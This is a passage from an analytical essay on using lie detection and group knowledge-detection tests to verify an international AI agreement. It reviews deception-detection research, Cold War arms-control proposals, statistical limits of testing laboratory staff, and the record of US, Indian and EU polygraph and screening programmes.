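Other programs analyse recordings of how people speak and move. *SVC 2026*, by Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), describes a competition held that year in which 18 teams trained programs on videos from courtrooms, laboratories and a talk-show game. The organisers then tested the programs on other recordings. The winning program was right 71% of the time. It described each person's facial movements in words and used a language model to interpret the description.

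The next two teams were right about 57% of the time. Their other published scores imply that both programs gave almost every clip the same answer. Giving every clip that answer would have scored within three percentage points of either program, so the 57% overstates what they could do. A year earlier, one of the leading entries had reached 60% in the final stage, according to *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2025). There may be real progress at the top, but so far the evidence for it comes from one team.

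High scores on courtroom videos are particularly hard to interpret. Miah and colleagues trained a program on transcripts, voices and faces together, and its accuracy was about 83% on clips from real trials but only 60% on the laboratory lies about liking and disliking people. The trial clips count as lies if the court found the defendant guilty, so the program may have partly learned which defendants juries believe. General-purpose video and audio models not trained for the task scored 49% to 53% on the laboratory lies.

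Critics of military interest in these tools argue that software for reading speech patterns, vocal stress and facial expressions lacks scientific backing and will compound errors, as Sternstein (2026) reports in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*

### How people use a machine's verdict

Inspectors would have to decide how to use a lie detection tool's output, and an imperfect tool can change how they treat people. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) trained a text classifier on true and false statements about weekend plans. It was right 67% of the time overall, but it correctly identified 81% of the lies and only 53% of the truthful statements.

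The researchers then asked 2,040 people to judge one statement each. All of them knew that half the statements were lies. Without the classifier, only 19% accused the writer of lying. In another group, people could buy the classifier's prediction for five pence, and about a third did. Of those who bought it, 58% accused the writer.

To test whether the buyers were simply more suspicious people, the researchers let a third group ask for the verdict but then withheld it. In that group, 28% of the people who asked made an accusation, which was not significantly more than among those who didn't ask. A fourth group received the verdict without asking. When the machine called the statement a lie, 40% of this group made an accusation, compared with 85% of the buyers.

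The classifier is now several years old, but the behaviour may well persist with better ones. An inspecting state that has paid for a lie detector and insisted on it in negotiations seems more like the buyers than like the people who were given a verdict without asking for it. Its inspectors might readily accept the machine's verdicts. If they did, with this classifier's error rates they would accuse about 461 truthful people in the laboratory along with 16 insiders.

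### Interviews between states

Nearly all of this research involves people speaking freely in their own language. An engineer interviewed under an international agreement might speak through an interpreter, which would give the engineer extra time to think. The interpreter would also choose the words that the inspectors hear, so software that analysed the translated transcript would partly be analysing the interpreter's wording.

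Velutharambath and colleagues cite research showing that speaking a second language without an interpreter makes truthful accounts simpler and less detailed, so that they resemble lies. Human interviewers could also mistake an honest engineer's hesitation over English grammar for deception, since Hartwig and Bond found that people strongly associate deception with appearing incompetent.

A sign of lying in one culture can be a sign of honesty in another. Velutharambath and colleagues report that liars in individualistic cultures say "I" less often than truthful people, while liars in collectivist cultures say it more. Unexpected questions and requests for sketches also give inconsistent results outside the West. Classifiers work best on people from the culture that produced their training data, and 82% of the research reports Loconte and colleagues reviewed used English data. Inspectors would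 want to test any of these methods on engineers from the inspected state before relying on it. They would need that state's permission, and they would have trouble confirming which engineers had told the truth.

The state would also prepare its staff. Unexpected questions should help against rehearsed answers, but the first engineers interviewed can tell the others what the inspectors asked and what evidence they showed. Inspectors could reduce this problem by interviewing several people at once and saving some evidence for later rounds.

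A government official may also sit in on the interview, as has happened in inspections of weapons programmes. This gives honest engineers a reason to be tense and brief, and makes an unguarded remark like the colleague's mention of the "other project" much less likely.

Truthful staff will also have secrets to protect. An AI engineer may know trade secrets, security weaknesses or details of permitted military work, and revealing them could be a crime. An engineer who avoids these subjects will give fewer checkable details and may contradict the records, as an insider would. The two governments could agree in advance on a list of protected subjects and let engineers say openly that they may not answer, so they wouldn't need a cover story. Insiders could say the same thing, but if several engineers refused to discuss the same building in the same month, the inspectors would have a reason to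 ask for access to it.

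## Testing many people for knowledge of one violation

If several engineers refuse to discuss the same building, their refusals together are more informative than any one alone. During the Cold War, some researchers proposed a similar use of lie detection, called knowledge detection, to verify arms control by testing officials and scientists for knowledge of violations. If the results from many people together pointed to a place worth visiting, inspectors would not have to prove that any particular person had lied.

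### Bohn, Gerard and Orlansky

Lewis Bohn first suggested the idea in a January 1956 memorandum for RAND. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) summarises a later version, in which inspectors would look for violations "in people, not in places". They would concentrate on people at various levels who knew of a violation. Bohn meant this to supplement physical inspection.

Ralph Gerard, of the University of Michigan's Mental Health Research Institute, called for "truth detection" in *To prevent another world war* (Gerard, 1961). Statesmen would take lie-detector tests while speaking officially for their countries, and technicians from an opposing country or the United Nations would run the tests. A leader who wanted the world to believe a statement could volunteer for a test.

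Gerard's proposal has the same weakness as any test of one person. With the polygraph from the earlier examples, a failed test only about triples the odds of deception. A leader could also promise restraint sincerely and later change their mind. Bohn's version avoids both problems by testing many people about something that has already happened.

The US government soon had the idea assessed. Jesse Orlansky of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advised the Pentagon, wrote a secret report on lie detection in 1962, and the Defense Department released most of it two years later. In *An Assessment of Lie Detection Capability*, Orlansky (1964) found that the department's agencies had carried out about 200,000 polygraph examinations in ten years without compiling objective data on whether they worked. He still took knowledge detection seriously, and thought better lie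 detection could become one means of inspection under an arms control agreement.

### Random interrogation

The United States wanted inspectors to visit Soviet factories and test sites, and the Soviet Union would not accept nearly as many visits as the Americans thought necessary. Orlansky saw knowledge detection as a possible way around this. The scheme would work as follows:

1. The two sides identify the scientists, officers and politicians whose positions would let them know about troop movements, new weapons or nuclear tests.
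2. Inspectors regularly interrogate some proportion of these people, probably choosing them at random.
3. If the results suggest a violation, inspectors demand a physical inspection of a particular place or activity.

Inspectors could then make fewer visits without losing confidence that the other side was complying. They might also learn things that no visit would reveal. Plans leave little physical evidence, and a new kind of weapon may have features that existing sensors can't detect. Under an AI agreement, forbidden research that needs only a few people and ordinary computers would be similarly hard to detect.

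Orlansky argued that looking for knowledge in a group is in some ways easier than deciding whether one suspect committed a crime. A criminal verdict has to be extremely reliable, whereas inspectors need only leads, which become significant when they turn up in several people. Inspectors could also use standard questions, score the results automatically, and test many people at once. Orlansky thought the exact accuracy of the test was "not critical". A less accurate test would limit what the method could achieve, but apart from that, inspectors would mainly have to interrogate more people.

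### Counting the people who fail

This argument is partly right. Suppose inspectors give all 1,000 staff of an AI laboratory the polygraph test from the earlier examples, which flags 80% of insiders and 24.6% of truthful people. With *k* insiders on the staff, the expected number of flags is

1,000 × 0.246 + *k* × (0.80 − 0.246) = 246 + 0.554*k*

Each insider raises the expected number of flags by only about 0.5, because a truthful person in the same job might have failed anyway. If the results are independent, the number of flags in an honest laboratory will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.246 × 0.754), or about 14.

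| Laboratory of 1,000 staff | Expected flags | Excess over an honest laboratory | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insiders | 246 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 insiders | 257 | 11 | 0.8 |
| 60 insiders | 279 | 33 | 2.4 |
| 200 insiders | 357 | 111 | 8.1 |
| No insiders, but a false-alarm rate five points higher | 296 | 50 | 3.7 |

A project with 200 insiders would be unmistakable, but one with 20 would be hard to tell from an honest laboratory. Suppose inspectors raise the alarm at 269 flags. An honest laboratory would reach that number about one time in 20, and a laboratory with 20 insiders only about one time in five. The project would need about 60 insiders before inspectors had an 80% chance of raising the alarm.

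Orlansky was right that testing more people helps against chance errors, as long as the share of insiders stays the same. In a group of 10,000 with 200 insiders, the excess would be 111 flags and the standard deviation 43, so the excess would be 2.6 standard deviations instead of 0.8. But if the larger group contained only the same 20 insiders as before, their 11 extra flags would be even harder to notice.

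The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. If honest staff are more nervous than the inspectors assumed, and the false-alarm rate is 29.6% instead of 24.6%, the laboratory will produce as many flags as one with 90 insiders and the assumed rate. Testing more people does not help, because the number of extra false alarms grows with the size of the group. Among 10,000 honest people there would be 500 extra false alarms, more than eleven times the standard deviation.

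A five-point error is plausible, since nobody seems to know how often scientists fail when a rival country's examiner tests them. The failure rate could also change between visits because of a diplomatic crisis, a colleague's arrest or a rumour about what the inspectors are after. An error in the other direction would be just as damaging, because 90 insiders could go unnoticed if the staff were calmer than expected.

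Anything that affects many people at once also invalidates the standard deviation of 14. If the results of any two people have a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation becomes

√(1,000 × 0.246 × 0.754 × (1 + 999*r*))

If the correlation between engineers is only 0.01, which is too small to notice in any one pair, the standard deviation is about 45. Even 60 insiders would then add less than one standard deviation.

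Inspectors can reduce the problem by choosing a stricter threshold. At the threshold that catches only 20% of insiders, an honest laboratory produces about 9 flags, with a standard deviation of 3, and a laboratory with 20 insiders produces about 13. If the extra nervousness raises every truthful person's score by the same amount, the rise that produced 50 extra false alarms at the lenient threshold produces about 4 at this one. That is the increase in flags expected from 23 insiders, compared with 90 at the lenient threshold. Inspectors who counted 13 flags still could not tell whether the laboratory had a secret project or only nervous staff.

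Inspectors could also test the staff before the agreement came into force and look for changes. The inspected state would then have a reason to frighten its staff before the first test, so that later results looked reassuring. A comparison with a laboratory known to be honest would be better, but inspectors would need another way to know that it was honest.

### Drawing a sample

Orlansky's scheme doesn't require inspectors to test everyone. If they choose 100 of the 1,000 staff at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the 20 insiders is

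1 − C(980, 100) / C(1,000, 100) ≈ 88%

where the fraction is the number of samples that contain no insiders divided by the number of all possible samples. The chance that at least one insider is in the sample and fails the test is about 81%.

These percentages overstate the test's usefulness. The average sample contains two insiders, and the test flags about 26 people, including one or two insiders. It would flag about 25 people in a sample of the same size from an honest laboratory, so the inspectors would probably have an insider on their list without knowing it. They would still have to interview or investigate everyone on the list.

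Random sampling may be more useful as a deterrent. If inspectors drew a new sample of 100 every month, each insider would have a 72% chance of being tested at least once within a year. The state would have to prepare all 20 insiders for the test or keep finding excuses for their absence. This testing would also produce about 290 false alarms a year.

### Finding a place by testing a group

If inspectors decide that a laboratory has too many flags, they still can't tell from the number of failed tests where to go. A recognition test might help them find the location. In the earlier Norvale example, the inspectors already knew the name of the town, but they can also present several possible towns and look for the one that draws the strongest response across the group. Researchers call this the searching concealed information test.

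In 2010 Meijer, Smulders and Merckelbach tested 12 people who were pretending to belong to a terrorist organisation and knew the target, location and date of an attack. By averaging the group's skin responses, they correctly identified all three details. Ben-Shakhar points out that this case was artificially easy because all 12 people knew the answers, whereas real groups of suspects usually include some who know nothing.

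In a later experiment, each question depended on the response to the one before. In *Detecting Concealed Information from Groups Using a Dynamic Questioning Approach*, Meijer, Bente and colleagues (2013) had each of 20 groups of five students choose a country, a city and a street for an imaginary attack. The five students then sat separated by dividers while names of countries appeared on the wall and sensors measured each student's sweating. If the group's average response to one country was high enough, the experimenter moved on to cities in that country, and then to streets in the chosen city.

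The procedure found the right country for 19 of the 20 groups. It found the right city for 13 of those 19, and the right street for 7 of those 13. It stopped without naming a complete location for 9 groups, and for 4 it named a wrong location in the right country. When the researchers ran the same rules on random numbers, a single question produced the right option 4% of the time and a wrong one 17% of the time.

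This result is promising for inspectors, because 7 of the 11 complete locations that the procedure produced were right, and a wrong one would waste a visit rather than end an engineer's career. The result also supports Orlansky's view that a group is easier to read than an individual. On the question about countries, the effect size was 1.12 for individuals and 2.70 for groups of five. These correspond to accuracy indices of about 0.79 and 0.97, by the formula used earlier for brain waves.

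Averaging helps because people's irrelevant reactions differ and tend to cancel out, while the reaction to the right answer is shared. If everyone in a group of *n* people knows the answer, the group's effect size should be roughly √*n* times the individual one. For five people this predicts an effect size of 2.5, close to what Meijer and colleagues measured.

The list of options has to include the right answer, so inspectors need some intelligence first, such as satellite images of five large, unexplained buildings. Wolsink and colleagues tried to do without a list by using their map with a moving dot. They took the point where each informed participant's skin response peaked and asked how much of the road around it investigators would have to search. After one run, searching a quarter of the road would have found the imaginary bomb about 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Japanese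 police use searching tests in real cases, for instance to find a murder weapon, but Ben-Shakhar knew of no research on how well they work in those cases.

### When most of the group knows nothing

In a laboratory with 20 insiders among 1,000 staff, the insiders' reactions make up only a small part of the average. If a share *q* of the group knows the answer, the effect size for the group becomes roughly

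*q* × 1.12 × √*n*

assuming that insiders respond as strongly as the students did to the names of countries. For the whole laboratory this is 0.02 × 1.12 × √1,000, or about 0.7. If the inspectors offered five towns, the right one would draw the highest average response about 40% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. If they had already narrowed the group to the 100 people at one data centre, including all 20 insiders, the effect size would be about 2.2 and the right town would come first about 84% of the time.

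The inspectors would therefore do better to test 100 well-chosen people than all 1,000. Even the 40% would help if the inspected state allowed only one visit, since it doubles the chance that the inspectors go to the right building.

The calculation assumes that honest people respond equally to all five towns, and even a very small difference would invalidate it. Across the whole laboratory, 20 insiders raise the average response to the right town by only about 2% of a standard deviation. Honest staff could easily react that much more to one town because it has a famous football team or an odd name. As with general nervousness, a slight reaction shared by everyone can outweigh a strong reaction from a few people.

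It is easier to correct here, though. The inspectors could show the same five towns to people in the same region who have no connection with the laboratory, and subtract their average responses from the staff's. They could also replace any town that stood out to these outsiders. The correction would fail if the laboratory's staff had their own innocent reason to notice a town, such as a supplier's office there.

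Asking several questions is another way to separate insiders from everyone else, because insiders should all respond to the same town, month and code name. An honest engineer might respond to Quenby on one question and to March on the next, for unrelated private reasons. Breska, Ben-Shakhar and Gronau (2012), in *Algorithms for detecting concealed knowledge among groups*, tested two methods on data from three earlier experiments. One method relied on insiders responding alike. It compared the pattern of responses for every pair of people, used a statistical technique to extract the strongest shared pattern, and scored each person by how closely they fitted it. The other, simpler method averaged everyone's responses to find the likely answers, then looked for the people who responded most to those answers.

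In most cases, both methods distinguished informed from uninformed people nearly as well as a standard test in which the examiner knows the answers. They needed at least two informed people in the group, and preferably five or more. If a secret project had 20 insiders, testing the whole laboratory would include enough of them, but a random sample of 100 people would include only about two.

*Psychophysiological detection of concealed information shared by groups* (Breska, Zaidenberg and colleagues, 2014) reports a new experiment with slightly weaker results. The researchers had 22 groups of four to seven people plan either a kidnapping or a bank robbery, choosing five details such as the city. They then tested each person on both crimes, so everyone was guilty of one and innocent of the other. With large groups, the searching test separated guilty from innocent people as well as the standard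 test did. With small groups, it did worse but still better than chance.

These experiments make it plausible that inspectors could learn a location by testing a group, without knowing it in advance. But the conditions differed greatly from those in a laboratory where only one person in fifty is informed. The volunteers had also made the plans together and all knew the same details, whereas a government could tell one insider the town, another the code name and a third neither.

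### Loyal liars and ignorant leaders

Several of Orlansky's objections to knowledge detection apply equally to AI. One was that lie detection might not work between people of different cultures, who may disagree about when deception is acceptable and what counts as evidence of it. Orlansky wanted research on this before anyone relied on the method. He also wanted standard questions, perhaps played from a tape. A recording would prevent the examiner's tone from influencing the answers, but engineers in Beijing and San Francisco might still respond differently to the same questions.

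Another objection was that leaders might show no signs of deception when they misled foreigners for what they saw as the good of their country. Similarly, an engineer who believes that the secret project protects the nation may deny it without feeling guilty. This is a strong objection to the usual polygraph test, but it seems weaker against recognition tests. The students in the group experiments had done nothing wrong and were following instructions, but their skin responses still revealed their plans.

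The objection that key leaders "need not lie" if nobody tells them about the violation is harder to answer. It nearly defeats Gerard's plan to test statesmen, because a government could appoint a spokesman who knew nothing. Bohn's plan to question people at various levels holds up better, because somebody has to do the work. But the state would presumably supply the staff list that the inspectors sampled from. If it left 15 of the 20 insiders off the list, the chance that a sample of 100 out of 1,000 included any of the other five would fall from 88% to 41%. The inspectors would have to check the list against payrolls, building passes and company records, which the state also controls.

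People could also refuse to take the test. Orlansky noted that American law did not allow anyone to force a person to take a polygraph test, and doubted that a test would work on someone who wouldn't cooperate. If 50 of the 1,000 staff refused on principle, the inspectors would have more refusals than there were insiders. Treating every refusal as suspicious would be unfair and would make it hard to pick out the insiders among those who refused, but excusing everyone who refused would let insiders easily avoid the test.

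Above all, Orlansky had no evidence that the Soviet Union would accept interrogations more readily than visits. A senior Soviet judge had recently called lie detectors "loathesome to our legal ideals", though he said this at the trial of an American spy pilot and also complained of brainwashing. Orlansky also thought Soviet scientists were at least as capable in this field as American ones, so they could presumably have trained Soviet officials to beat the test.

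Orlansky answered most of these objections by calling for more research. The report recommended spending about $500,000 a year on lie detection for several years, five times the existing amount, mainly to improve the military's own interrogations. Arms control would also benefit if the research succeeded.

### From nuclear weapons to AI

Interest in the idea faded during the 1960s. In an undated letter from about 1967, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg told Gerard that he had come across the truth-detection paper through a reference in a book. He asked for newer work on the subject, and whether the US government's arms control agency was supporting any. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, reviewed several ways of learning about violations from a country's own people, including regular interrogation of prominent scientists and engineers. Portnoy thought that such schemes intruded on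 national sovereignty more than was necessary, and probably more than governments would accept. (The review favoured letting citizens report violations by post.)

Writers on AI later described a similar problem. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, examined how controlling very capable AI would differ from controlling nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong later observed that nuclear weapons require rare materials and large specialised equipment, while AI research needs only skilled researchers and computers. Verifying an agreement, they wrote, would therefore take "incredibly intrusive monitoring of scientific personnel and computers" throughout the countries involved. Their argument applies more to research on better algorithms than to today's large training runs.

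Lie detection would be one way to do the monitoring. Some people in online discussions of AI risk are enthusiastic about it and hope that brain scanning could soon make deception so hard that people could cooperate far more. Baker and colleagues worry that governments would abuse lie detection.

Knowledge detection makes this concern more serious because it would give governments the equipment, trained examiners and legal precedent to test thousands of scientists at a time. A government could use the same tests on a laboratory's staff to learn the name of a dissident as well as the name of a hidden town.

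Unlike individual tests, group tests can keep each engineer's responses secret, because inspectors who want only a place to visit don't need to know who responded to Norvale. The two governments could agree on equipment that reports the group's average response for each town and deletes everything else. No honest engineer would then face suspicion for failing, and the state could not use the results to find out who had given its secret away. But the inspectors could not choose people to interview by how strongly they responded, and they could use the methods that look for insiders with matching patterns only if the equipment ran those methods internally.

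Both sides would have to trust the equipment and agree in advance on what result is credible enough to justify a challenge inspection. A slightly higher average response to one town out of five might persuade the inspecting state, but the inspected state could argue that its engineers had only seen the town on the news. The inspectors could check whether that explanation was plausible if they had tested outsiders on the same five names beforehand.

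## How institutions have used lie detectors

Governments that want to agree in advance on what a lie detector result means could study the American agencies that have tested their own staff for decades. The best-documented example is the US Department of Energy, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons. Like a leading AI company, the department employs scientists who know valuable secrets, and many of the department's scientists objected to the polygraph.

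### The Department of Energy

In 1998 intelligence evidence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets, and suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory. Lee took a polygraph test that December and passed, but FBI examiners who later read the same charts disagreed. Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling classified information, though never with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one.

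Until March 1999, the US Department of Energy used the polygraph only to investigate specific incidents. That month it began screening about 800 people in high-risk programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Later that year Congress told the department to extend the screening to 13,000 people, although the Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, thought 800 was enough.

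The Department of Energy commissioned the National Research Council's review in November 2000. When the Council announced its conclusion that the polygraph was too inaccurate for employee screening, the committee's chairman, Stephen Fienberg, said that national security was "too important to be left to such a blunt instrument", as CBS News' *Not Close Enough For Government Work* reported. In April 2003 the department still proposed to keep using the polygraph for screening, in a programme that could have covered more than 20,000 people. Spencer Abraham, Richardson's successor as energy secretary, cited the war in Iraq and the threat of terrorism. He also argued that the department already followed the Council's advice, because a failed test led only to an investigation.

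This defence has some merit, since the Council had recommended exactly that for agencies that insisted on screening. But it doesn't solve the problem of missed spies. Only about 4% of the department's first 2,000 tests had led to further testing, and in the earlier example, a threshold that flagged roughly that share of employees missed five of the ten spies.

Senators from both parties criticised the plan, and the department backed down in stages. In September 2003 its deputy secretary told Congress that mandatory screening should cover about 4,500 people. A revised proposal in 2005 drew comments from ten sources, only one of which supported relying on the polygraph. The final rule, the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), requires a test in only five situations:

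- a review of someone's file raises concerns about undisclosed foreign ties
- an employee will join work involving another agency that requires a test
- an employee will move to another agency that asks for one
- the department selects an employee at random
- the department is investigating a specific incident with a possible foreign connection

The department expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006–07. It described the change as an end to screening without specific cause, which is not quite accurate, because people picked at random have given no cause. Otherwise, the rule applies the polygraph where the evidence for it is strongest, to specific incidents and people already under some suspicion. The rule is still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its current regulations.

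### What follows a failed test

Under the 2006 rule, a case that begins with a worrying file goes roughly as follows:

1. The department's counterintelligence staff review the employee's security file. If they find signs of hidden foreign ties, the department can order a test.
2. The employee gets at least ten working days' written notice and must consent in writing. They can consult a lawyer at their own expense, but the lawyer can't be in the room during the test.
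3. The examiner goes over the relevant questions beforehand and records the session. The questions can cover subjects such as espionage, sabotage and leaks, but not the employee's thoughts or beliefs.
4. The examiner reads the charts. A "significant response" means consistent reactions to the relevant questions, and "no opinion" means that the examiner can't tell.
5. If questions about foreign ties remain, investigators can examine the employee's finances and travel, conduct a long interview and repeat the test.
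6. The head of counterintelligence recommends whether the employee should keep access to secrets. The manager of the employee's programme decides, and if the two disagree, the Energy Secretary does.
7. An employee who loses access can ask the head of their part of the department to reconsider.

The department may not punish anyone, or recommend withdrawing their access, "solely" because of a polygraph result. The rule offers some protection, but a manager who has seen the result may give more weight to an unexplained trip or a debt, and nobody could easily show that the polygraph had made the difference.

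Employees can refuse the test, and the department is not allowed to record a refusal in their personnel file. But it must withdraw access to the secrets in question from anyone who refuses, which for a weapons scientist could mean losing the work they were hired to do.

Every appeal also stays inside the department. Three commenters asked for an independent oversight board, and the department declined, pointing to its training standards and to checks by the Defense Department's polygraph institute. It also refused to give people copies of their recordings as a matter of course, since these could reveal investigative techniques. (They can file a request under freedom of information law.)

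FBI polygraph examiners ask about drug use, crime, foreign contacts and the handling of secrets. According to Defense One (2025), an analyst then reads the results, and people whose results are inconclusive can retake the test the next day. Defense One also reported that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, had granted waivers to two senior staff members who did not clear their polygraphs, so they could still receive high-level security clearances. The waivers may have been sensible because truthful people often fail the test, but few junior employees could expect the same treatment.

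### Spies who passed and innocent people who failed

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until 1994, and at least ten of the agents he exposed were executed. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 1994 inquiry found that Ames had passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. In the 1986 test, the polygraph showed a reaction when he was asked about approaches from foreign intelligence services, but he gave an innocent explanation and passed. Ames later said that the KGB had told him simply to relax.

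CIA investigators had better evidence than the polygraph. Ames had paid $540,000 in cash for a house while on a government salary, and a colleague had reported his unexplained wealth in 1989. The case supports the National Research Council's worry that when someone passes a polygraph, an agency may relax its other precautions, although the CIA was also slow to investigate the money for other reasons.

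Ana Montes, a US defence intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba, passed a polygraph test in 1994 and kept spying until 2001. Robert Hanssen, the most damaging spy in the FBI's history, never took one. While looking for Hanssen, the FBI wrongly suspected Brian Kelley, a CIA officer. Kelley passed a polygraph, but the investigators still suspected him. They may have been right not to treat a pass as proof of innocence, but an agency learns nothing from the test if it believes only the results that fit its suspicions.

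Leak investigations have also produced the opposite error, in which a truthful person fails the test. In 1982 the Pentagon tested 25 people to find a newspaper's source, as *25 Take Lie Tests as Pentagon Seeks Disclosure Source* reported at the time. John Tillson, a Pentagon official, failed and faced dismissal. George Wilson, the reporter who had written the story, then told the Pentagon that Tillson was not the source, an unusual step that most people who fail by mistake cannot rely on.

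These cases show that the errors found in experiments also happen in real investigations, with serious consequences. But they can't establish how often the test is wrong, because nobody hears about spies who are never caught, and agencies seldom publicise their investigations of innocent people.

### Admissions and deterrence

Agencies have kept using the polygraph partly because people tell examiners things that investigators would not otherwise learn. In 1983, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that security officials at the National Security Agency cared more about what people admitted during the test than about the polygraph charts. For example, an applicant might mention an undeclared foreign bank account, which the agency could check without understanding how the polygraph works.

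Experiments support part of this reasoning. In the "bogus pipeline" method, which Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described in 1971, researchers attach people to an impressive machine that does nothing. The researchers convince people that the machine works, for instance by having it "detect" answers they have already secretly obtained, and then ask embarrassing questions. People who believe in the machine admit to more prejudice and other unflattering things than people who fill in an ordinary questionnaire. Neal Roese and David Jamieson reviewed 20 years of such experiments in 1993 and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

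This effect is moderate, and the people in these experiments had little to lose by being honest, far less than someone hiding an illegal training run would. The effect also depends on people believing that the machine works, so an agency that relies on the effect has a reason to exaggerate the polygraph's accuracy.

Such exaggeration is less likely to convince scientists. A panel that reviewed the department's counterintelligence work for Congress in 2000 considered the polygraph essential, but found that many laboratory staff had a "very negative" attitude towards it. AI engineers could also read the research on polygraphs. An inspector might still learn something from engineers who were unsure whether the polygraph works, but would probably do better by asking honest questions and promising confidentiality.

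Belief in the polygraph can also produce false confessions. An innocent person who fails may conclude that further denial is useless, or begin to doubt their own memory. In 1990, police in Peekskill, New York, gave 16-year-old Jeffrey Deskovic a polygraph test about a classmate's murder and told him he had failed. Deskovic confessed after hours of questioning and spent about 16 years in prison before DNA identified the real killer. In 1999, US Navy investigators questioned Daniel King, a codebreaker, for weeks after a routine polygraph test. King signed a confession to espionage and spent 520 days in custody before the Navy dropped the case.

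Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel tested the effect of false evidence in 1996. They told students typing on a computer not to touch a certain key, then made the computer crash and falsely accused them of touching it. Among students who had been typing slowly, 35% signed a confession without a witness, and 89% did when a witness falsely claimed to have seen them touch the key. A failed lie-detector test could have the same effect as the false witness, though nothing serious depended on these confessions.

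Deterrence is the other main argument for the polygraph. Someone who expects to take a test may decide not to sell secrets, or not to apply for the job. The National Research Council accepted this possibility and thought that random tests probably deter more than scheduled ones. The Department of Energy cited that view when it kept random selection. But nobody has measured how many spies the polygraph deters, and it may also deter honest people. Managers at the weapons laboratories warned that it was hurting morale and recruitment. An AI laboratory, whose staff can easily find other jobs, might lose even more people.

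When the Council published its conclusions, the criminologist Frank Horvath argued that agencies use the polygraph because they have no alternative for catching spies. Critics reply that agencies could examine financial and travel records more thoroughly and reinvestigate their staff more often. In the Ames case, at least, the financial records were better evidence than the polygraph.

### Searching for leakers in 2025 and 2026

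Under the second Trump administration, American agencies have used polygraphs widely to look for people who talk to journalists. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials, but several agencies have confirmed or announced tests.

In March 2025 the Homeland Security Secretary, Kristi Noem, promised more lie-detector tests to find leakers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon is latest agency to announce leak investigation* (2025). The FBI began similar tests in April, and a spokesperson said the leaks could have damaged the bureau's security protocols (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2025). By July the questions had reportedly widened. *The FBI is using lie detectors to test employee loyalty* (Marcus) describes a *New York Times* report that the bureau had questioned dozens of staff and asked a senior employee whether they had said anything negative about the FBI director, Kash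 Patel. In May 2026 Patel told the Senate, "I don't order any polygraph tests", but several people familiar with recent tests told the *New York Times* that he had ordered them, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

The Pentagon also began giving staff polygraph tests in early 2025. That spring an adviser to the Defense Secretary complained to the White House that the adviser's own team might soon be tested, and the White House paused the tests. By October the Pentagon had drafted a plan for random tests and strict non-disclosure agreements at its headquarters, where more than 5,000 people work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon plans widespread random polygraphs, NDAs to stanch leaks* (2025). A former senior official saw some merit in random testing but thought the real aim was to frighten people who might speak to the press.

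In summer 2026, several dozen officials, including senior commanders, took polygraph tests after the press reported secret details of US weapons stocks, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026). Two of CBS News' sources said nobody failed the questions about leaking to the media.

This result is hard to interpret. At the 24.6% false-alarm rate used earlier, the chance that 36 innocent people would all pass is only about 1 in 26,000, so the examiners must have used a much stricter threshold or accepted innocent explanations for strong reactions. At the strict threshold used earlier, 36 innocent people would all pass about 72% of the time, but a leaker would also pass 80% of the time. A clean result would therefore be weak evidence that the leaker was not in the group. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill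 (2026), who spent 27 years at the CIA, is wary of the certainty such tests can appear to convey.

The Justice Department was threatening its senior officials with lie-detector tests by late November, according to *Trump DOJ's Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* (McHardy, 2026).

Arranging a test can be risky too. Thompson, Himes and Swalwell (2025), three members of Congress, wrote to Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem about staff suspensions at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA's acting director had reportedly sought access to another agency's secret programme, although staff advised that previous leaders had not needed such access. Access required a polygraph. *Politico* reported that the acting director took the test and failed, and that Homeland Security then suspended several career staff, calling the test unsanctioned. An inspector's local partners in a laboratory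 might face similar treatment if a test embarrassed someone powerful.

### Indian courts and European borders

India went further than the United States in using brain recordings as evidence. In 2008 a court in Pune convicted Aditi Sharma of poisoning a former fiancé with arsenic, citing a Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling test. Sharma sat silently with electrodes on the scalp while investigators read out statements such as "I bought arsenic". Software then analyzed the recordings for signs that the statements had prompted memories of taking part in the crime, not just of hearing about it. No independent research had shown that the software could distinguish these two kinds of memory. An expert committee convened by the Indian government had found the method unscientific, and a higher court later released Sharma on bail during an appeal.

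In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), India's Supreme Court ruled that forcing someone to take a brain test, a polygraph or a "truth serum" violates their right against self-incrimination and their personal liberty. People can still volunteer for these tests. Courts cannot admit the results, but they can admit evidence that police discover because of a voluntary test. If a treaty adopted the same rule, the result of an engineer's voluntary brain test could not be used as evidence of a violation, but a data centre that inspectors found because of the test could be.

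The European Union paid about €4.5 million for iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 and held trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Before their journey, travellers used a webcam to answer questions from an animated border guard. Software analysed their small facial movements for signs of lying, and the result contributed to a risk score for the human guards.

In an early experiment with 32 people, the software correctly classified about three-quarters of both liars and truth-tellers. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 2,500 of every 10,000 honest travellers. A journalist from *The Intercept* tried it at the Hungarian border in 2019 and answered 16 questions honestly, but the software classified four of the answers as lies. Although one person's result proves little, that error rate is close to the experiment's.

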